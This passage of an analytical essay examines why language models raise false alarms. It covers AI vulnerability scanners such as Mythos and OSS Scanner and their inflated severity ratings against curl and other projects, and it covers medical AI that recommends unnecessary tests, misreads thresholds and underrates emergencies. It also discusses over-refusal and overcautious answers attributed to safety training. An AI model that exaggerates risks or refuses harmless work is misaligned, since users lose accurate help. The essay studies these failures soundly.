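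The benchmark from another vendor, Fluid Attacks, included harmless code that looks vulnerable. Moya's *Fluid Attacks' AI SAST outperformed coding agents in our vulnerability benchmark* gives the full counts for 100 real flaws and 100 lookalikes. Half of each group involved SQL injection and half involved cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in other visitors' browsers.

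| System | Real flaws flagged | Lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Attacks' scanner with gpt-5-mini | 72 | 66 |
| Fluid Attacks' scanner with Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 | 30 |
| Fluid Attacks' scanner with GPT-5.5 | 19 | 14 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 | 0 |

These are false positive rates in the strict sense, because Fluid Attacks knew how many harmless cases there were. With gpt-5-mini, the scanner flagged 72% of the flaws and 66% of the lookalikes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fluid Attacks recommends this version because it found the most flaws at the lowest cost, but its precision was 52%, and flagging all 200 cases would have given 50%. Opus 4.8 separated the two groups better, though it still flagged 30 of the 100 lookalikes.

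Claude Code's perfect record is hard to interpret because it may have recognised a lookalike as safe or never opened the file. Fluid Attacks' scanner picks out suspicious code for its model to judge, but the coding agents had to search 98 million lines themselves. Claude Code missed 92 of the 100 real flaws, so it probably did not examine most of the lookalikes either.

### Which findings did the reviewers see?

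The largest set of checked findings comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, describes a scan by Mythos of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly always from one of six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202.

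| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| not real | 165 | 9.4% |

A precision of 90.6% is far above anything in Semgrep's tests. However, Mythos had overrated 31% of the real flaws (493 of 1,587).

In Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, the company Echo argues that the reviewed findings are unlikely to be a random sample. The published counts support this, since reviewers had assessed 28% of the findings that Mythos rated high or critical but only about 1% of the other 16,817. It is also unclear how the high-rated findings were chosen for review. If reviewers started with the most convincing ones, precision for the rest could be much lower. For example, if only half of the 4,450 unreviewed high-rated findings are real, precision for the whole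 high-rated group is about 61%.

An earlier figure suggests that results depend on which findings are reviewed. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) cite Anthropic's April statement that security contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. They object that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many false alarms the model's unfiltered output contained. By May, only 69% of the real flaws had kept a rating of high or critical, although that should be easier than matching the reviewer's rating. Evidently, either the first batch was more favourable than later ones or the reviewers had become stricter.

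In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which thousands of raw AI findings yielded 99 checked reports for six projects. The rest may not all have been false alarms, since this kind of filter can also remove duplicates and trivial bugs.

The choice of findings also affects the 31%. Reviewers who look only at findings rated high or critical can discover that Mythos overrated some, but not that it underrated others. Echo's comparison is a little fairer because it covers 27 published flaws, including 19 that Mythos had rated below the top level and so could have underrated. The severity given by independent scores and the projects' own developers was lower than Mythos's for 13 of the 27 flaws and higher for only one.

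In two of those 13, Mythos gave a rating that would suit the typical flaw of that kind, but overlooked conditions that make the attack much less serious. In Temporal Server, a program for managing long-running tasks, it found that one customer's area could control tasks in another, and rated the flaw critical. The developers rated it low because the attacker's area must already hold a privileged internal credential. Mythos also gave a critical rating to a flaw in MinIO, a storage program, where the attack needs the administrator's own key and only lets the attacker read data. MinIO's developers rated it medium.

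### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

Mythos also scanned curl, the subject of the false `strcpy` report in 2023. Stenberg had accepted an offer to use the model but never got access, so someone else ran the scan and sent him the results on 6 May 2026. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg says curl's security team spent several hours on the five reports. They accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's API documentation already mentions.

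The documentation matters because curl is also a library, a set of functions that other programs call. According to curl's vulnerability disclosure policy, a problem that arises only when a program uses these functions in an undocumented way is probably not a vulnerability. One of the policy's examples is a user name that contains a line break, which can disrupt the messages curl sends to a server. Security researchers call this CRLF injection and often treat it as a vulnerability. The curl project doesn't, because it makes few promises about cleaning input, and programs can remove line breaks they don't want to send.

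If the documentation promised that curl would remove line breaks, the same code would be vulnerable. Only the documentation would differ, so a model can trace the code perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict. Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, makes the same point in Zorz's (2026) interview, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*. A function that runs any command it receives may be doing what the library is meant to do. GitHub's agents therefore record what each part of a program is for before they look for flaws in it, and a researcher checks every report before GitHub sends it.

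Stenberg later published the whole scan under his username, bagder, as *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06* (2026). It includes a standard that every finding had to meet:

1. The dangerous value comes from outside the program.
2. No earlier check stops it.
3. The type of the data doesn't rule the problem out.
4. The code can run in a normal build.
5. The consequence is concrete, such as a number of bytes written past the end of a buffer.

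The `strcpy` report would have failed on the second point, so this standard blocks the mistake that was typical of 2023. But none of the five points requires checking whether curl's documentation already excludes the use that causes the problem. The entries in curl's list of known risks were reviewed in a separate step and all dismissed as "user-behavior disclaimers", although statements of that kind can decide whether a finding counts.

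The scan did better overall than the verdict on the five findings suggests. It also described about twenty bugs without calling them vulnerabilities, and Stenberg writes that there were "barely any false positives" among them. He thought the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, since other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl. But he considers AI tools in general "significantly better" than any traditional analyser at finding security flaws, and warns that projects which don't use them leave flaws for attackers to find.

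### Forty-five more in November

Anthropic then started OSS Scanner, a free service. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that it uses Mythos and other Claude models. On 5 November, the service sent curl's developers 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports the developers' initial verdicts.

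| Verdict of curl's developers | Mythos, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| total | 5 | 45 |

Precision in November was 91% if we count reports that found any real problem with the code (41 of 45), but 11% if we count only those that found a vulnerability (five of 45). Anthropic presented all 45 as vulnerabilities. The report in the last row recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

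The 11% is partly a result of curl's policy. The developers had recently decided to class more of the unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, so they might have accepted some of the 36 as vulnerabilities earlier in the year. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) puts the share of all incoming reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%. About another 43% of the reports in 2026 had described ordinary bugs. OSS Scanner's batch had a somewhat smaller share of vulnerabilities than usual, but a far smaller share of reports that described no real bug.

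*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the volume of reports forced the curl project to move those of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker. Many of the reports that reach curl now concern strange combinations of options. Stenberg's blog describes sequences of calls that do something unexpected but that no real program is likely to make, and others that fail every time, so a programmer would notice at once. In such cases, the models are right about what the code does but wrong about whether it puts anyone at risk. In the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg describes the models as "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context".

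In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg adds that human reporters, like models, have trouble telling a bug from a vulnerability. But some of the scanner's findings are serious. According to Stenberg's blog, Luna Tong, an Anthropic employee, used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. curl kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. In rare conditions, a malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and run code on the user's computer.

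### Testing a suspicion by running the code

Checking findings by hand is slow and expensive. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate by the security company Contrast Security for a program of 1.8 million lines. The AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Paying an engineer to review them, at half an hour each, would cost $128,000. Developers therefore try to discard false alarms before a person has to read them.

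Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, screens out false alarms by running the code. Its first experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only read the code, produced too many false alarms to be practical. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the system that replaced them in 2026. Each copy of a model searches one file on its own virtual machine. It is told, in essence, that this part of the code contains a bug and that it should find the bug and build a test case.

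The test case might be a web page that should make Firefox misuse its memory. The model opens the page in a version of Firefox with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects illegal memory access. If nothing happens, the model can revise the page or drop the idea. If the tool reports an error, the suspicion was right, and the finding goes to Mozilla's engineers, who remove duplicates and write a fix. Mozilla reports that such systems can "dismiss unreproducible speculation". Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs that Mythos had found this way, and Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity.

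Mozilla's instruction is as leading as Semgrep's 2025 prompt, since both companies told the model that a flaw exists. Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, says in CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop* that AI tools tend to give users what they ask for, even when it isn't there. This does little harm if a test then removes the wrong guesses. Bourzikas, too, found that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than other models, and he singled out its ability to write code that proves a flaw is exploitable.

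A test is most useful when its result settles whether a bug is a vulnerability. Mozilla assumes that an attacker could exploit any serious memory error, and it rates such errors by the symptoms of the crash, so a test that produces the right kind of crash is almost enough proof. curl's developers also consider whether the program used curl as documented and whether anyone would do this in practice. A test can show what a program does without showing what its developers have promised it will do. OSS Scanner's reports came with code that reproduced the problems, yet curl accepted only five as vulnerabilities. The Mythos scan in May had likewise reproduced at least two of its five findings by running code.

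### Does a good test show good reasoning?

A test that discards wrong guesses can make the output reliable even if most of the guesses are bad. Let *p* be the share of a model's suspicions that are right, *t* the share of right ones that pass the test, and *f* the share of wrong ones that pass. The precision of the final reports is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a model suspects 1,000 flaws and only 50 are real. If testing confirms 90% of the real flaws and 0.5% of the others, the reports will contain 45 real flaws and about five false alarms, a precision of 90%. If 500 of the suspected flaws had been real, precision would have been 99%. Since a tenfold improvement in the model's judgement raises precision by only nine percentage points, high precision after testing is weak evidence about the model's reasoning.

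A fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. It raises few false alarms about crashes because it reports only crashes that happened, even though it doesn't reason about concepts such as buffers.

Still, the bugs that fuzzers missed are some evidence that the models do more than guess. In one of Mozilla's examples, Firefox limits the number of rows that an HTML table cell can span, to fit it in 16 bits, which can hold values up to 65,535. But a span of 0 has a special meaning, and a table with more than 65,535 rows could use it to get around the limit. Fuzzers had missed this for years. A judge who only looked for missing checks would have called the code safe, because it does contain a check. To write the short page that triggers the bug, a model had to find the one case that the check doesn't cover, and it's hard to see how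 it could do that by resemblance alone.

Judging how often the models reason this well requires knowing about their failed attempts, and Mozilla has published only a little about those. Its engineers had earlier stopped a family of attacks by freezing the basic objects those attacks altered. In the system's logs, they saw many attempts at the same attacks, all of which failed. The models may have been repeating a method that works on typical JavaScript programs without noticing that Firefox had blocked it. But a human attacker might try it too, since an attempt takes almost no effort when a test will show whether it worked.

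## Is an exaggerated risk a misreading of the case or a cautious threshold?

It can be either, depending on the task. When four older models predicted diabetes, their many false alarms came mostly from a low threshold, because they could tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones about as well as standard statistical methods. When newer models judged patched code, they raised false alarms mostly because they could hardly tell it from the unpatched version. But a low threshold isn't always a sign of caution. A cautious judge should raise its threshold when false alarms have worse consequences, and the four diabetes models rarely adjusted correctly to the consequences of errors. General caution also can't explain why ChatGPT Health underrated about half of the emergencies in one test.

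### Two ways to raise a false alarm

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge can tell cases apart from how readily the judge raises an alarm. In this theory, the judge gives every case a score for how dangerous it looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Dangerous cases score higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlap, so no threshold can catch every dangerous case without flagging some harmless ones.

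Let *H* be the share of dangerous cases that the judge flags and *F* the false positive rate. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(98%) is about 2. A judge who can't tell the cases apart at all has a *d*′ of zero at any threshold.

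| Judge | Dangerous cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | *d*′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good discrimination, neutral threshold | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 92% |
| good discrimination, low threshold | 98% | 50% | 2.0 | 92% |
| poor discrimination | 69% | 50% | 0.5 | 64% |

The ROC curve plots *H* against *F* for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

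Two of these judges flag half of the harmless cases, but they need different remedies. The one with good discrimination can cut its false positive rate to 16% by raising its threshold, and will still catch 84% of the dangerous cases. If the judge with poor discrimination raises its threshold to reach the same false positive rate, it will catch only 31% of them.

### When most alarms should be false

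In 1980 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for choosing a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a disease. Benefit is what treatment gains for a patient who has the disease, and Harm is what it costs a patient who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average if *p* × Benefit is greater than (1 − *p*) × Harm, which is true whenever *p* is above

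*p*\* = Harm / (Harm + Benefit).

Suppose 1,000 people call a medical helpline, which can send them to hospital or tell them to rest at home. The benefit of sending someone with an emergency is 49 times the harm of an unnecessary trip, so hospital is the better choice when the probability of an emergency is above 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. The helpline knows exactly how likely an emergency is in each group of callers.

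| Callers | Number | Chance of an emergency | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| worrying symptoms | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| unclear symptoms | 300 | 3% | 9 |
| mild symptoms | 600 | 0.5% | 3 |

The total cost of each policy is the number of unnecessary trips plus 49 times the number of missed emergencies.

| Who goes to hospital | Unnecessary trips | Missed emergencies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
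| nobody | 0 | 22 | 1,078 |
| worrying symptoms only | 90 | 12 | 678 |
| worrying and unclear symptoms | 381 | 3 | 528 |
| everyone | 978 | 0 | 978 |

Under the best policy, the helpline sends 400 people to hospital, and 381 of them don't need to be there. About 95% of the alarms are false, even though the helpline has judged every caller's risk correctly. If an unnecessary trip were five times as bad, the threshold would rise to 5/54, or about 9%, and the helpline should send only the 100 callers with worrying symptoms. It would know no more about the callers than before, but false alarms would drop from 381 to 90.

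The right threshold depends on where the model is used. In HCPLive's *Physicians should not use ChatGPT for clinical recommendations study indicates*, the researcher Williams describes 2024 models as "almost fine-tuned to say, 'seek medical advice'". Williams thinks this is right for the general public but not always for an emergency department, where an unnecessary intervention can harm the patient and use up resources.

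### How to tell the explanations apart

Minimal pairs can't always separate poor discrimination from a low threshold. A helpline that correctly gives one patient in a pair a 10% chance of an emergency and the other a 3% chance will still send both to hospital if its threshold is 2%. Over-refusal is ambiguous in the same way, since a model that refuses a harmless request may have misread it or have a very low threshold for refusing. But a low threshold can't justify a false alarm when the decisive detail removes the danger altogether, as the length check did in curl.

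An experimenter can measure discrimination directly by asking the judge for a probability instead of a verdict, or by showing it both cases and asking which is more dangerous. A cautious judge that understands the cases will rank them correctly even if it would raise an alarm about both.

The other test is to change the consequences of a mistake. If a false alarm would do more harm, a cautious judge should raise fewer alarms, dropping those it was least sure about. A judge that raises alarms out of habit will answer as before, or change its answers in ways that have little to do with the consequences.

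Yes-or-no verdicts alone give a rough idea of how well a model tells vulnerable code from safe code. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's largest test of code, GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions and 84% of the patched ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.5. Grok 4.3 flagged 78% and 57%, a *d*′ of about 0.6. Grok's net score was more than twice GPT-5.2's, but by this measure the two models were almost equally bad at telling the versions apart, and the main difference was GPT-5.2's lower threshold for flagging code. Raising that threshold would therefore have prevented many of GPT-5.2's false alarms but also made it miss many more flaws.

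### When the patient sounds upset

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with doctors on three decisions: whether a patient can manage at home, whether they need to see someone in person, and whether they need a test or referral. The 1,954 cases came from Reddit posts, summaries of cancer patients and two collections of written test cases. GPT-4o reworded them by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the patient's tone more colourful (emotional or colloquial) or more uncertain. Together, the original and reworded cases made 6,232 scenarios.

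Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience gave 7,356 annotations, and none of them saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer for each case was the majority view of three physicians on the original version. On the original versions, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. This comparison gives the physicians an advantage, because their own votes set the correct answer and at least two of every three had to match it.

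Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewording often made this worse. A low threshold for recommending care could explain this, but it should also mean that fewer patients miss necessary care, which didn't always happen. For visits and tests, DeepSeek-R1-32B often recommended unnecessary care and also often withheld necessary care, so it was having trouble telling which patients needed care.

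Changes of tone caused some of the largest drops in accuracy. GPT-4o lost 10.1 percentage points when the tone became colourful and Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points with every type of rewording. Only the Reddit posts and the cancer summaries were rewritten in a different tone, so the drops from tone may partly reflect a harder mix of cases.

A more basic objection is that a patient who sounds more distressed may really be more ill, and that GPT-4o may have accidentally changed medical details when it reworded the cases. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which most physicians gave the same answer before and after the rewording. They compared each reworded case with its own original and averaged over all four types of rewording.

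| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Overall | Manage at home | See someone in person | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

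One of DeepSeek's figures must be wrong, because the three decisions average −10.9, not the reported −14.2. The figure for managing at home may be missing a digit, since −10.7 would give that reported average.

The researchers chose these cases because the physicians' answers were stable, so that stability isn't a finding. But two of the models still lost 13 or 14 points on the same cases. The remaining effect for GPT-4o is modest, though the average includes the changes of gender and so doesn't show how much of its 10-point drop with a colourful tone would remain on these cases. Gourabathina and colleagues also acknowledge that a physician's yes-or-no answer can stay the same when the case has changed a little. For example, a rewording might raise the chance of serious illness from 1% to 1.5%, which wouldn't change a doctor's decision but could push the case past a very low threshold.

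MedGemma-27B was the most stable model but had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, so its stability is no sign of good judgement.

A constant threshold, however low, doesn't explain why wording has such a large effect. The tone may have made the patients seem more ill, or it may have lowered the threshold, as when a doctor orders a scan to calm an anxious patient. In both cases the model is responding to a surface cue. However, all five models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and models have since become much better at similar medical tests, such as Kim and colleagues' questions about the Einstellung effect.

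### Do the alarms depend on the cost of a mistake?

In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University tested both discrimination and the response to costs. They used a public dataset on 768 women that records eight facts about each, such as age and blood glucose, and whether she developed diabetes within five years. Four models from 2024 read each woman's data and answered HIGH or LOW. The researchers also trained linear probes, like those in the study of vulnerable code, to predict diabetes from each model's internal activity.

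The probes' AUC was 81% to 83%, about the same as that of standard statistical classifiers on these data. The models therefore encoded nearly all the risk information that anyone has extracted from these eight facts. Their verdicts leaned strongly towards HIGH when the prompt didn't mention costs.

| Model | Women with diabetes rated HIGH | Other women rated HIGH | *d*′ | Implied cost of a miss |
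|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% | 1.5 | 13 false alarms |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% | 1.1 | 4 false alarms |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% | 1.3 | 7 false alarms |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% | 1.4 | 6 false alarms |

The last two columns follow from the two rates if we assume bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 83% corresponds to a *d*′ of about 1.35, so the models' verdicts separated the two groups about as well as the probes did. Most of the false alarms therefore came from a low threshold or the limits of the data, not from misreading the patients.

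The last column shows how many times worse than a false alarm a missed case would have to be for the model's threshold to be the best one. The calculation uses the rule that, at the best threshold, the slope of the ROC curve equals (Harm/Benefit) divided by the odds of the disease. Of the 768 women, 268 had diabetes. The resulting ratios are not absurd. If a false alarm leads only to another blood test, a doctor could reasonably accept six false alarms to avoid missing one case.

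However, the thresholds often did not move correctly when Liu and colleagues told the models how harmful each kind of error was. They said, for example, that missing a patient was 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, or the reverse, and tried 11 ratios in three wordings. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, the ideal threshold falls from 33% to 5% when a miss goes from twice to 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. When false alarms are the more harmful mistake, the same change in the ratio raises the threshold from 67% to 95%. A model passes this test if its answers shift towards HIGH as the stated harm of a miss grows, and towards LOW as that of a false alarm grows.

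Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed, and these were the two larger models with the original wording. In most of the others, the model responded more to the size of the number than to which mistake it described. With the sentence "A missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert", Qwen-2.5-32B became less likely to answer HIGH as X grew.

The models took some account of how bad each mistake would be. Telling them that both mistakes were equally bad moved all four towards LOW. With the original wording, the two larger models also gave slightly but noticeably different answers depending on which mistake was worse. The test covers only the direction and order of the changes, so even the two combinations that passed may have moved their thresholds by the wrong amount.

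These models had to answer immediately with one word. Liu and colleagues didn't test models that reason before answering, or doctors, who may be no better at converting "20 times as costly" into a threshold. The result still weakens the idea that the models leaned towards HIGH because they had weighed the costs. A model can encode both the risk and the costs without combining them properly.

### How rare is "rare"?

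A model can also raise too many alarms because its probabilities are too high. Suppose the threshold is 2% and the model estimates a side effect's probability at 4% when it is really 0.1%. The model will raise a false alarm even though its threshold is fine. If it exaggerates every risk in this way, it may still rank them all correctly, in which case the problem won't show up in its AUC.

Vanderbilt Health describes a study in which Nicholas Jackson, Jessica Ancker and Katerina Andreadis posed patients' questions to four older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and examined the numbers the models attached to words for risk.

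| Word | European Commission's definition for drug labels | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| rare | up to 0.1% | up to 4% |
| uncommon | up to 1% | up to 12% |
| common | up to 10% | up to 36% |

The models put the upper limit of "rare" 40 times too high, but that of "common" only about four times too high. They kept the words in the right order. People often misunderstand these words too, and the models probably learned them from ordinary writing, where a rare event can happen one time in 25. If so, they used the everyday meanings where the words have special ones, which would be overgeneralisation rather than caution. However, the study covered what the models tell patients, so it doesn't show that a model that reads "rare" on a drug label will act as if the risk were 4%.

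The models also often gave no number, especially when the question sounded anxious or the condition was severe. This may have been a form of tact or caution, but the researchers' earlier work shows that patients prefer numbers. Vagueness is also a problem in advice on prevention. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, compared 35 models' responses with 142 official US recommendations. The models departed from the recommendations mainly by avoiding definite statements, though newer models were markedly closer to them.

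### When "no information" counts against a trial

Researchers who review medical evidence have to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results. The standard tool for this, ROB2, has 22 questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, grouped into five areas. A flowchart converts the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model drafts the answers and an expert corrects them.

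The experts rated 47 of 276 trials of treatments for children as high risk (17%), but the model's own answers would have given that rating to 101 (37%). In a separate comparison of four models, the strongest ones overused "no information", an answer the flowchart often treats like an unfavourable one. Chintalapati and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models overcautious.

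But the model had less information than the experts. The system used GPT-3.5 and gave it only the three paragraphs that seemed most relevant to each question, so "no information" may sometimes have been the right answer given those paragraphs. In the separate comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.60 with one paragraph to 0.71 with the whole paper, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so many errors remained even with the full text.

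Some exaggerated risk ratings may come from misapplying the tool. If a paper says only that a trial was randomised, without explaining how, the answer is normally "no information". But the guidance makes an exception for a large trial run by an experienced team and published in a journal with strict word limits, where the answer is likely to be "probably yes". A reader who has learned to penalise every missing detail will miss this exception.

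Small errors also add up in this tool, because one high-risk area is enough to make the whole trial high risk. If the five areas were independent, a 3.7% chance of a high rating in each would make 17% of trials high risk overall, and an 8.7% chance would make 37% high risk. An increase of five percentage points in each area would therefore be enough to explain the gap between the experts and the model.

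The experts' ratings are an imperfect standard. When two experts rated the same 20 trials, their agreement was fair to moderate (a kappa of 0.40), partly because reviewers set different thresholds for calling something a risk. The experts also saw the model's answers before giving their own, which may have biased their ratings towards the model's and made the gap between the two look smaller than it was.

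### Tests that patients don't need

Two reports from autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other about whether models recommend too many tests. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in which 24 AI systems wrote plans for 200 real patient visits. The tests and referrals they recommended cost an average of $314 per visit at Medicare rates, compared with $97 for the treating physicians. The physicians had ordered no tests in two-thirds of the visits, and every system recommended some for those visits, often a "boilerplate panel".

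Ordering a standard panel looks like a response to a typical visit rather than to the particular patient's problem. But the physicians had met the patients, while the systems had only a written note, and someone who knows less about a patient has more reason to order tests. The physicians' plans also may not have been the best ones. When the researchers told the systems to be cost-conscious, the gap narrowed but did not close. This suggests that the systems' thresholds move in the right direction when costs matter more, unlike those of most combinations in the diabetes study.

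Six leading models showed more restraint in the other study, which came from Ben-Gurion University and Clalit Health Services in Israel and appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the models advised against unnecessary tests and treatments in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary ones in only 0.6%.

The low rate of missed care matters because a model could avoid unnecessary tests by never recommending any. *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (Blizovsky, 2026, in Hebrew) explains that the researchers ruled this out by writing 225 scenarios based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against wasteful medicine. In some scenarios the patient needed nothing, and in parallel ones the researchers added details that justified a test or treatment. The models' error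 rates correspond to a *d*′ of about 4, far above the 1.1 to 1.5 for diabetes. But the diabetes task is harder, because nobody can predict diabetes perfectly from eight facts, while these scenarios include the details needed to determine the answer.

Choosing Wisely's advice has been public since 2012, so a model trained on medical writing may have learned "don't scan ordinary back pain" as the typical answer, along with the usual exceptions. The high scores therefore don't prove that the models worked out each case from principles. The Stanford study used ordinary visits, where there may have been no well-known warning against the tests that the systems added. That could explain why its results were so different.

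The errors in the Israeli study were concentrated in a few topics. The models recommended unnecessary electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in 28.3% of answers about low-risk patients. They recommended unnecessary ultrasound scans in 42.8% of cases of small thyroid lumps found by chance. According to Swan, doctors disagree in areas like these. The models' answers also varied, with some models recommending an unnecessary test in fewer than 10% of answers and others in as many as 80%.

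The thyroid errors illustrate how an exaggerated risk can come from misjudging the benefit. Xie et al. (2026) note that ultrasound finds thyroid lumps in up to 60% of healthy people, that 90% to 95% of the lumps are benign, and that most of the cancers grow slowly. A 5% chance of cancer would be above many reasonable thresholds if finding the cancer early saved lives, as it does with many cancers. But when early detection helps little, Benefit is small and the threshold should be high. A model that treats a thyroid lump like a typical suspected cancer could get the probability right and still recommend a scan too readily. The published error rates are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

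Doctors' habits suggest that overtesting doesn't come only from caution. HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) reports a study of 7,089 American internists and nearly 900,000 of their patients. Patients were less likely to get any of 25 low-value services if their doctor scored in the top quarter on a test of general medical knowledge. The study can't prove that knowledge was the cause, but we wouldn't expect overtesting to be related to knowledge if it came only from caution.

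Warnings from a model can also be mostly right in practice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya in which a model checked clinicians' notes and gave a red alert when they appeared to contain a harmful mistake. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, and only 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in just 19.5% of these visits, and the experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6%. Some of the alerts may still have exaggerated the danger, since safe advice isn't always necessary, but a model whose alarms were mostly baseless would probably not have got such ratings.

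### Missed emergencies

If models were simply cautious, they would miss few emergencies. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and others that tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for health questions, on written descriptions of patients. ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, including cases of respiratory failure and of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Its ratings also changed significantly when family or friends in the description presented the symptoms differently.

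This doesn't show that the same model exaggerates some dangers and overlooks others for a single reason. ChatGPT Health is a different system from the ones that recommended too much care, and its developers may have set a higher threshold to avoid alarming people. Different thresholds could produce both kinds of error even if neither system misread a case.

A judge who goes by resemblance should make more specific errors, missing emergencies that look like minor illnesses and exaggerating the risk of minor illnesses that look serious. Diabetic ketoacidosis, for example, can begin with thirst, tiredness and vomiting, which could easily be mistaken for a stomach bug.

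| Patient | Judge with a low threshold | Judge who can't tell cases apart | Judge who goes by resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| emergency that looks like one | alarm | alarm at its usual rate | alarm |
| emergency that looks minor | usually alarm | alarm at its usual rate | no alarm |
| minor illness that looks like an emergency | usually alarm | alarm at its usual rate | alarm |
| minor illness that looks minor | sometimes alarm | alarm at its usual rate | no alarm |

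Resemblance fits several of the results better than general caution does, including the effect of a patient's tone, the concentration of errors in topics such as thyroid lumps, and a reassuring relative making an emergency seem less urgent. Caution better explains the diabetes predictions, because the models there separated the patients about as well as the data allowed but leaned towards HIGH. The two can also work together, with resemblance determining which cases look dangerous and the threshold determining how many of them the model flags.

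A good test would present all four kinds of patient to the same model. Gourabathina and colleagues changed how patients sounded while trying to keep the danger the same. The Israeli researchers changed whether a test was necessary while keeping much of the description. Neither experiment alone shows whether a model that sends a healthy but frightened patient to hospital would also send a calm, seriously ill one.

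## How does training turn a few examples into an overbroad rule?

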